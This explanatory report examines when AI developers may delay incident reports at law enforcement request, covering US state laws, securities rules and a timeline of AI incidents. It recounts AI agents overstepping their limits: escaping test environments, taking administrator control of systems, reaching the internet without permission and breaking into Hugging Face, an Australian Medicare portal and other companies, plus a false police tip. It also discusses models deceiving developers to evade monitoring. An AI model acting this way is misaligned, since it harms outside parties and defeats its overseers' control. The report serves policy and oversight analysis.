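# Delaying AI security incident reports at the request of law enforcement

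## What it means to delay an incident report

An incident report is an account of a security failure that an organisation must give to someone else, usually within a fixed time. State laws in the United States and the European Union's AI Act have only recently imposed this duty on developers of advanced AI. Where the failure may also be a crime, police or a security agency sometimes ask the developer to keep quiet while they investigate. The developer must then work out whether the law lets it delay reporting, to whom, and for how long. A delay clause is a provision that lets an organisation postpone a required report or notice on stated grounds. American lawmakers wrote such clauses into laws on stolen personal data long before they regulated AI.

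Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications on a live State Department website, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In October 2026, a new White House task force on AI responded by demanding that developers disclose such incidents immediately. It would not tolerate late reports and expected full cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24 in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. Prompt disclosure and cooperation can conflict, because investigators may want the developer to stay silent. The task force named no penalties or means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

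### Three kinds of incident

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as the parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone who copies them can run the model on machines the developer doesn't control. Stealing a model means copying its weights, whether the thief is a foreign intelligence service or an employee.

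In a misuse incident, a customer, or an intruder in a customer's account, gets the model to do something harmful, such as help with a break-in elsewhere. The person does not take the model's weights.

In the remaining kind of incident, an agent (a model equipped with tools that let it act) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance issued in October 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, calls this an "SI control incident". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates with the AI system.

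One event can be both a control incident and a cyberattack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a control incident for OpenAI and a cyberattack on Hugging Face. Control incidents can also be hard to distinguish from misuse. If an outsider hides a command in material that the agent reads (prompt injection), NIST, NSA and CISA count the resulting action as instructed, so it falls outside their definition. A developer may not know for days which kind of incident it has, and the reporting period may already have started.

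### Who has to hear, and by when

A developer may have to tell three audiences about the same incident. An authority report goes to a government body, which may keep it confidential. Affected-party notice goes to the people or organisations the incident has harmed or exposed. Public disclosure is a statement anyone can read, such as a securities filing or a post on the company's site. The October guidance has a separate practice for each. Other sources use these terms more loosely, though NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserve "incident reporting" for formal notice to a designated authority and treat the continuing exchange of safety knowledge as a separate activity.

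Each duty has its own reporting clock, the time allowed between a defined event and the report, and these clocks differ in length and in what starts them. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover critical safety incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). A company listed on an American stock exchange has four business days to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident, counted from when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to investors. Under the October guidance, public statements about control incidents should give details "as early as feasible", with no set number of days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary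 SI incident practices*.

Alder AI is an invented company whose shares trade in New York. At nine on a Monday morning, it discovers that an intruder has copied a model's weights, along with passwords belonging to a hospital that uses the model. In this example, a state law gives Alder 72 hours from discovery to report to a state office, and its contract gives it five days to warn the hospital. On Tuesday Alder decides that the theft is material, which makes its public filing due the following Monday. The same day, the FBI asks Alder to keep the theft quiet because the bureau expects to make an arrest, and the Attorney General then formally permits Alder to delay the filing for 30 days.

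The Attorney General's permission covers only the filing, so Alder must still report to the state by nine on Thursday. It must also warn the hospital by Saturday, unless the contract has its own delay clause. The Department of Justice (2023) warns companies in its guidelines on such permissions that other reports may be due in the meantime. The permission may also cover only part of the filing, if the Attorney General finds that Alder can safely publish the date of the theft while holding back its nature and scope.

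### Requests, determinations and orders

Silence can rest on very different legal footings.

| | Who decides | Effect on a reporting clock | If the company speaks anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay request | The company, after police or an agency ask | None, unless a delay clause gives the request effect | It breaks no law merely by declining the request |
| Delay determination | An official with legal power to make the finding | Postpones the reports that the delay clause covers, for a stated period | It breaks no law where the clause only permits delay |
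| Nondisclosure order | A court, or an agency acting under a statute | Depends on the order and on the reporting law | It breaks the law and risks a penalty, such as a finding of contempt of court |

People who write about data breaches often confuse requests for silence with orders. Barracuda's *Understanding breach notification delays* (2022), a security vendor's blog post, says that investigating agencies "prevent the organization from issuing public notifications". In *Is delaying notification for law enforcement purposes ever unreasonable?* (2014), the pseudonymous blogger Dissent discussed a case in which police had asked the retailer Spec's to stay quiet, and wrote that law enforcement, "it seems", can only request silence, not order it. Dissent is right about a bare request. The company remains free to disclose the breach, though doing so would lose the investigators' goodwill and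 perhaps ruin the investigation.

A company that agrees to an officer's request to delay a report is in an awkward position if no delay clause applies, because its reporting deadline still stands and the officer has no power to suspend it. Some laws do give such requests legal effect. California's personal data breach law, the first of its kind in the United States, lets a law enforcement agency ask for delay if notice would impede a criminal investigation.

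Neither the investigator nor the company can make a delay determination. Under the securities rule, the Attorney General must find that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in writing. An investigator who wants a delay has to persuade the Department of Justice, which claims sole discretion over whether to grant it and for how long. If the delay is granted, the company "may" delay but doesn't have to. An agency that wants a delay is supposed to find out first whether the company would agree to it.

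### Reasons to hold back

The familiar worry is that publicity will alert criminals, who may then "take steps to cover their tracks", as Barracuda puts it. An intruder who still has access can delete logs or abandon the server that would have identified him. Morrison Foerster's *The Benefits and Risks of Notifying Law Enforcement* notes that the victim's own network may hold the evidence investigators need to attribute an attack. The argument is probably stronger when model weights have been stolen, because a thief who learns that the theft has been noticed may make more copies, which nobody can recall, instead of leaving the copy on a machine that police can seize.

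Barracuda adds that delaying a report may even help the victims, if it leads to an arrest that leaves them less exposed. But an arrest does this only if the criminals have not already sold or used what they took.

The Department of Justice has published a more careful list of reasons. Some of them a company could recognise for itself:

- The attackers used a technique for which no patch or other good defence yet exists, so that disclosure could lead to more attacks.
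- The affected system holds information that the government regards as sensitive, and disclosure would expose it to further intrusion.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or another critical system, and word that it knows of the incident would undermine the repair.

Only the government is likely to know about some other grounds for delay at first. Disclosure might reveal a confidential source, a risk the Department rates higher when the company learned of the break-in only because an agency told it. Or the government may be about to arrest someone or seize the attackers' servers, and an announcement would threaten the operation. The first situation could easily arise for an AI developer. If an intelligence agency tells the developer that its weights are on a foreign server, a public statement would show the thief that somebody can see that server.

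These reasons for delay apply only in part when a model acted on its own. Time is still needed to fix flaws. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability, and publishing such a flaw before a patch exists would let others exploit it. The concern about alerting a suspect mostly does not apply, because a developer that has shut down its own agent has no suspect at large. There may be no legal offender either, since the main American hacking statute requires intentional access, and Fischer and Presta see no clear responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. If police do investigate, they may examine the developer's own conduct, in which case a rule designed for victims would benefit the party under investigation.

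The Department of Justice expects to grant few of these delays. It considers whether disclosing an incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was, and it says that disclosure poses such a threat less often. It expects that companies can typically describe what happened in terms general enough to be safe. *Department of Justice Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determination Guidelines*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, concludes that a delay will be unavailable for most incidents. The harms on the Department's list are plausible, but the list doesn't include a count of investigations that an early announcement spoiled, so it supports having an exception without showing how often anyone needs one.

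### Reasons to speak

People who have not heard of a danger cannot defend themselves against it. *Breach notification dilemma* (2014), a blog post by the law firm McGuireWoods, uses the example of two banks. Silence about a break-in may protect a bank's shareholders, but had the first bank not reported, the hacker might still be "hitting one company after another". Arnold and Llerena, who write on AI law, apply the same reasoning to software flaws that many companies share, and want governments to have the power to warn the vulnerable ones. An unpatched flaw can therefore be a reason either to delay a report or to share it. The choice seems to depend on whether the people who receive the warning can act on it. A company that can disconnect the affected system benefits from an early, private warning, even when there is no patch and a public announcement would be reckless.

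People already harmed have the clearest claim to be told, because they can't respond by changing passwords or searching their own logs until they know. When an AI agent causes the harm, they often have no connection to its developer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, wrote that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 had reached an outside party. He sells protection against such incidents, and the count is his own. But his complaint that the October guidance primarily addresses the organisations running the agents, rather than those harmed by them, matches the guidance's stated audience.

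Investors are in a similar position, since anyone who buys shares in a developer while it conceals the theft of its main asset pays too much. The Department of Justice says that prompt disclosure benefits several groups in many circumstances, and it lists investors first. This argument is starting to apply to AI developers, as Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a planned sale of shares to the public.

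Publicity also brings in people who can help explain what went wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers and employees of rival companies examined the published facts and asked questions that Arnold and Llerena judged invaluable. This is direct evidence for public disclosure, though from only one case. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators rather than through official channels.

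None of the arguments for secrecy is a strong objection to a confidential report to an authority. Kimberly Peretti of the Department of Justice made a related point in 2008, in a passage that Adam Shostack's blog quoted in *Department of Justice on breach notice*. She said companies resist notifying customers because it is expensive, because customers grow numb to warnings, and because it may alarm people who face no real risk. Telling law enforcement is cheap and does not numb customers to warnings. Telling a regulator that keeps the report confidential would not endanger an arrest either. The remaining risk is a leak, which grows with the number of officials informed, so Arnold and Llerena ask for clear confidentiality rules. Where a full report would interfere with repairs, they would accept a brief notice first and the details later.

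The hardest objection to assess is that a company may welcome the request, or may even have sought it. Godfrey (2026) reports in *Delayed Breach Notifications Draw Intensifying Scrutiny from State Attorneys General* that state attorneys general increasingly treat late notice as an offence separate from the breach, so a police letter requesting the delay is useful to the company. Barracuda readily accepts this excuse, calling such a delay "obviously" not the company's fault. Morrison Foerster advises that working with law enforcement gives a company a better story for its customers, and that the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission count such cooperation in its favour. Under the securities rule, the company can start the process itself by taking its reasons to the FBI. Officials test those reasons before anyone grants a delay, whereas an informal request from a friendly investigator may not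 be tested at all.

Companies also have reasons to be cautious about involving police. Morrison Foerster warns that once police are involved, the needs of the investigation usually come first, and that an agency may examine the company's own conduct, pass what it learns to regulators, or announce the case when the company would rather it didn't. Some companies prefer to tell no one. Hackers got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and the company never informed the FBI, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI was Hacked But Never Told FBI*, which relied on reporting by the *New York Times*. Outsiders can't tell whether a company stayed silent because police needed it to or because it wanted to, unless someone recorded at the time who asked for the silence and why.

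## How long AI incidents stayed undisclosed, and why

Public records give at least approximate dates for seven AI incidents between 2022 and 2026. The time between the start of an incident and the public learning of it ranged from five days to nearly two years. None of the public sources found for these incidents records a request to delay disclosure. That doesn't prove that nobody made one, because a law enforcement officer can ask by phone and neither side has to mention it afterward.

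Bracketed figures in the table are measured from the start of the event unless otherwise noted in the cell. Dates in the Medicare case are in Australian time, except the date of the prime minister's announcement in New York.

| Incident | Event | Developer learns of it | Authority report | Affected-party notice | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July, by OpenAI (10 days) |
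| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August (54 days) | 15 September, from the agency that runs the portal (88 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 23 September, by the prime minister (96 days) |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | By late July (two to three months) | No date found | No date found | 18 September (about four months) |
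| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September (72 days) | To the White House, no date found | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
| GTG-1002, a hacking group, uses Claude for espionage | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | During a ten-day investigation | During the same ten days | 13 November 2025 (about two months after detection) |
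| Hacker enters OpenAI's internal forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | None to the FBI | None found | July 2024, by the press (about 15 months after staff heard) |
| Linwei Ding copies Google's AI trade secrets | May 2022 to May 2023 | December 2023 (about 18 months) | By January 2024 | None found; Google was the victim | 6 March 2024 (about 21 months) |

A developer may stay silent because it doesn't know what its model did, prefers to wait or fears legal liability, or because an official has asked it to. The dates show how long the developer took to find out, but not why it waited afterwards. The only evidence for that is what companies, officials and reporters have said.

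### Late detection

Most of the delay in disclosing the Philadelphia incident came before Anthropic knew about it. The company's Claude Haiku 4.5 model was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on the police department's site for tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip saying it had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

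Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reported that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the incident, and the police heard about it nine days later, so a decision to wait can explain at most nine of the 81 days. Better monitoring would have helped the police far more than a stricter reporting deadline. Detection also seems to have been slow for the visa applications that Anthropic disclosed the same month. According to Hoefer, the model filed them in May and again in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the first batch.

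OpenAI also learned late that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory, a store of software packages that the test environment relied on. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

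Metz and Stone of Bloomberg reported that OpenAI knew by late May that models under test were exploiting a software flaw to get online. The company concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July, and according to its account of the response, the link to the Hugging Face break-in was made on 20 July. Several teams can have the facts of an incident well before anyone able to report it understands them. Any reporting deadline that runs from discovery therefore needs a rule about whose discovery counts.

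The amount of testing makes such failures more likely. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Even a very short deadline for notice would have done little for Hugging Face once the attack was under way, because the agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator access across several clusters of servers. Only an alarm before 11 July could have prevented the attack. By OpenAI's own estimate, the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new procedure, staff who receive an alert and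 can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity.

Hugging Face went public before it knew whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's network started an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. The public notice helped the companies make the connection, though OpenAI might have called anyway once it found the credentials.

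Google depended on an outside tester to learn what Gemini had done. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during cybersecurity tests run by a vendor called Irregular. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also breached real systems in Irregular's tests, and Irregular says it told the developers in late July. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, saying the test machines had live internet access although the models' instructions described a simulation.

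In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Casar had already asked in August about anomalies, and the letter says Anthropic's reply did not address the question. If anyone did see such traffic, some of what looks like late detection was a failure to act on a warning, as it was at OpenAI.

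### Waiting after discovery

The delay in the Australian case came from both late detection and a decision to wait. An OpenAI agent looking for figures on medicine spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

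Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual figure for this delay. The 84 days run from 18 June, the American date of the intrusion, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the interval is 83 days. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion for up to 54 of those days, and it knew but had not told Australia for at least 29.

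According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explains those 29 days by saying that it meant to finish investigating first and then brief the agencies in full. It now accepts that it ought to have passed on its early findings. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates and support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI thus admits that it chose to wait, and its explanation does not involve a request from police or an agency.

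Waiting did not give OpenAI a complete account in this case. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the company's later apology covered activity involving a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. OpenAI then expanded its response again to add a fire-history service. Wanting a complete account is a respectable motive for waiting, because first reports are often wrong. But an early notice with later corrections would have left Services Australia no worse informed, and the agency could have closed the hole in its website weeks sooner.

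The email's destination and wording added to the delay. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox for tips about security flaws and described its subject as a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and began work on the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency reported the matter that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard nine days after the email. He told the public on 23 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. About two weeks of the public's wait therefore came after OpenAI had given notice, while the Australian government worked out what had happened.

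OpenAI seems to have had a routine for reporting flaws in other people's software but not for reporting what its own agents had done with them. In July it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about a vulnerability one day after responders found the compromise. The Medicare email followed the same pattern, offering to brief the security team and recommending that it investigate the weakness. A reader could easily have mistaken the email for an ordinary bug report and missed that OpenAI's own system had broken in.

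On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting model misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, along with six reports. The reports did not appear to include the Australian breach. OpenAI puts incidents that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware reads the framework as deliberately permitting such a delay for security reasons. In effect, OpenAI has written its own delay clause. It says it intends to publish an initial notice on these cases "as soon as possible", but an outsider could not enforce that as a deadline.

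Victims who are notified late can lose evidence. Mitiga's co-founder, in his TechRadar article on the October guidance, points out that organisations typically keep audit logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Services Australia had seven days left before its logs of the incident were deleted when the email arrived, and the Philadelphia police had nine when Anthropic contacted them. If the three companies that Gemini entered heard nothing until Google confirmed the intrusions in September, their logs from May had probably been deleted.

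It is unclear why Google took until 18 September to disclose. It was the last of the four developers to do so, about seven weeks after the first, although Irregular says it warned them all in late July. The others had the same tester and a similar problem, so the technical investigation can't easily account for the whole difference. An official is also unlikely to have asked all four to stay silent, since they disclosed at such different times. An official could have asked Google alone, or one of the three companies could have objected, but there is no public evidence of either.

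The clearest decision not to disclose an incident publicly came in 2023. According to a *New York Times* story relayed by The Daily Beast, a hacker copied details from an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not call the FBI, because they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, though the FBI was better placed to investigate whether he had such ties. Because OpenAI did not tell the bureau about the breach, it is hard to see how the bureau could have asked the company to delay disclosure.

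A company can also delay disclosure by how it classifies an event. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* covers an incident separate from the Hugging Face breach. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they handled the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that it had treated the wiki incident as an instance of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and had handled the Hugging Face breach with a traditional security response. The Next Web accepts this distinction because only the breach had security consequences for a third party. However, OpenAI classified the incident itself, and that classification determined which procedure it followed.

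### Legal caution

Companies have a legal reason to say little. A candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in a case the company calls "completely without merit". Australia's government sought urgent advice on whether the Medicare intrusion involved any offence.

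OpenAI describes outside counsel as a key partner in its response to the Hugging Face breach, and says it retained experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist counsel. American companies often hire investigators through their lawyers so that they can claim legal privilege over the findings, which helps them resist handing those findings to an opponent in court. That arrangement affects what a company will publish about an incident, but it doesn't show that lawyers delayed the notice to Hugging Face, which OpenAI gave on the day it made the connection.

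The only direct statement on record about lawyers and delay came from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said after the Reuters report on the wiki incident that the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The statement does not address what the lawyers said about publishing the results.

OpenAI's two best-documented cases hint that the company discloses incidents faster when someone else is about to find out. It could expect more legal trouble from the Hugging Face breach than from the Medicare one, yet it told Hugging Face within hours and the public the next day. By then, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI's role would have come out soon anyway. No outsider is known to have noticed the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI took at least 29 days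 to disclose. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the Medicare review covered far more data, which could also explain the delay.

### Official requests

In five of the seven cases, police or a government agency knew before the public did, so an official could have asked for silence. The Hugging Face case is the most direct test of whether such requests delay disclosure. The company had already called the FBI when OpenAI made contact, and it announced the attack within days of the intrusion, including how the attackers got in and what they took. Any delay at an official's request was therefore short. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and the FBI declined to comment.

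Delaying disclosure at the request of law enforcement would have protected little in any case, because the attack came from another company's test and there was no suspect to alert. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. OpenAI's description of its initial response mentions lawyers, security firms, outside researchers and affected companies, but no police force or agency.

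In the tabled messages on the Medicare case, government staffers worried that OpenAI might reveal the breach before Canberra was ready to. Their worry did not amount to a delay request, but it shows a risk specific to incidents in which a government is the victim. The government may want silence while it prepares its public response, and a request made for that reason could look much like one made to protect an investigation.

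Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is more compatible with an informal request for delay. GTG-1002 is the company's name for a group that it assesses to be sponsored by the Chinese state and that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published the report on 13 November, about seven weeks after those ten days ended. An agency tracking the group could have wanted that time, but Anthropic could equally have spent it checking and writing the report. Whatever the reason, the gap delayed disclosure only to the public, because the company had already warned victims and spoken to authorities.

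The Ding case became public only after a criminal investigation. According to the Justice Department's indictment, Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains AI models; the indictment does not allege that he took model weights. Google detected further copying in December 2023, and the FBI searched his home in January. The public learned of the theft on 6 March 2024, when agents arrested him and prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

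An announcement in December might have ruined the case, since Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for early January. Delay clauses exist to prevent this sort of harm. Secrecy helped less than it might have, though, because Google's investigators had questioned him in December and he knew the company was suspicious. No public source records a request that Google keep quiet. Google may not have needed one, since it was the only known victim and few companies volunteer that an employee has taken their secrets.

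The absence of any recorded request is stronger evidence against a formal delay than against an informal one. A formal delay determination tends to leave a record, as it did when the networking company F5 told investors that the Justice Department had let it postpone its announcement. Google's listed parent company could use that procedure, but OpenAI and Anthropic could not because their shares did not trade publicly at the time of these incidents. An informal request becomes known only if someone writes it down and someone else obtains the document. Australians can read almost 100 pages of their government's messages because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them. Until the FBI's correspondence with Hugging Face or Google becomes public in the same way, outsiders cannot rule out a request in either case.

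## What US frontier AI laws and federal guidance require

No federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 identified only duties that apply to companies of every kind, such as securities filings and state laws on personal data. Three states have passed laws that go further. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

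None of the three laws has a delay clause, so a developer that holds back a state report at the FBI's request is liable for missing the deadline. This conflict should be uncommon, because the laws cover very few incidents and require reports to officials, not to victims or the public.

### Which incidents start a clock

The laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three define a critical safety incident in the same way. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents, lists four categories:

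- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

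A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

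A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a developer's best model, and the developer would owe no report under any of these laws unless somebody was hurt. The $1 billion threshold rarely applies, because the damage has to result from something the model did, and a fall in the developer's share price doesn't count. If the thief later uses the weights and someone is injured as a result, the theft becomes reportable. But the developer may never find out, because the thief is running the model on machines the developer can't see, so many thefts will never trigger a reporting deadline.

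Alder AI, the invented company whose weights an intruder copied, had 72 hours to notify a state office under a hypothetical law. The real statutes would set no deadline for reporting the theft alone, but Alder would still have to make its securities filing and notify the hospital.

The laws also require a developer to disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This faster rule doesn't close the gap, because a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, even if the thief's plans are dangerous.

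California's legislature deliberately narrowed the definition of an incident. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. One limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", and another lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

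SB 53's whistleblower provisions still use a wider definition of "critical safety incident", which includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It doesn't require the developer to report the theft.

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has suffered harm, and it is hard to apply in practice. Arnold and Llerena tested it against the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, or they may just have used every available means to finish a task. The exclusion for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill in a closed environment and was not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody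 and did limited financial damage. They concluded that the law arguably required no report. California officials have since said that the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI. Officials in New York and Illinois will apply the same wording but could interpret it differently.

### Who receives a report

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
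| Main deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
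| Public records requests | Reports exempt | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Delay clause | None | None | None |

The laws start the reporting period at different points, which matters to a developer under pressure to wait. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovering." A company whose teams each know part of what happened, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face breach, could dispute when it discovered the incident. The reasonable-belief test leaves less room for that argument. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), has two starting points and no rule for choosing between them. A developer that had the facts on Monday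 but didn't formally determine that an incident had occurred until Thursday would be unwise to count from Thursday.

The reports can be very short. A developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the California and New York forms, the developer also states whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may file amended reports as they learn more. These rules do not require a developer to name a suspect, describe an informant or reveal that police plan an arrest.

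Officials who receive an incident report can share it, so an investigator might worry about leaks. California officials may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must "strongly consider" risks to public safety, national security, trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same safeguard. New York officials may consider those risks but don't have to. None of these laws separately lists a pending criminal investigation, although "public safety" is probably broad enough to include one.

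The public will learn little from these incident reports. CalMatters noted that nobody can get California's reports through a records request, and that the state's annual summary will not identify the models involved. The annual summaries start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Each must leave out information that would compromise public safety or national security, so it need not describe an incident under investigation in a recognisable way.

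### Honouring an FBI request past the deadline

Suppose the thief keeps Alder's weights for two months and then uses the model to make a poison that injures someone. Alder learns of this at noon on 12 May 2027. The theft is now a critical safety incident. If all three laws apply, reports are due in New York and Illinois by noon on 15 May, and in California by 27 May. The FBI asks Alder to tell nobody until an arrest planned for 1 June. If Alder waits until then, it will report 17 days late in New York and Illinois and five days late in California.

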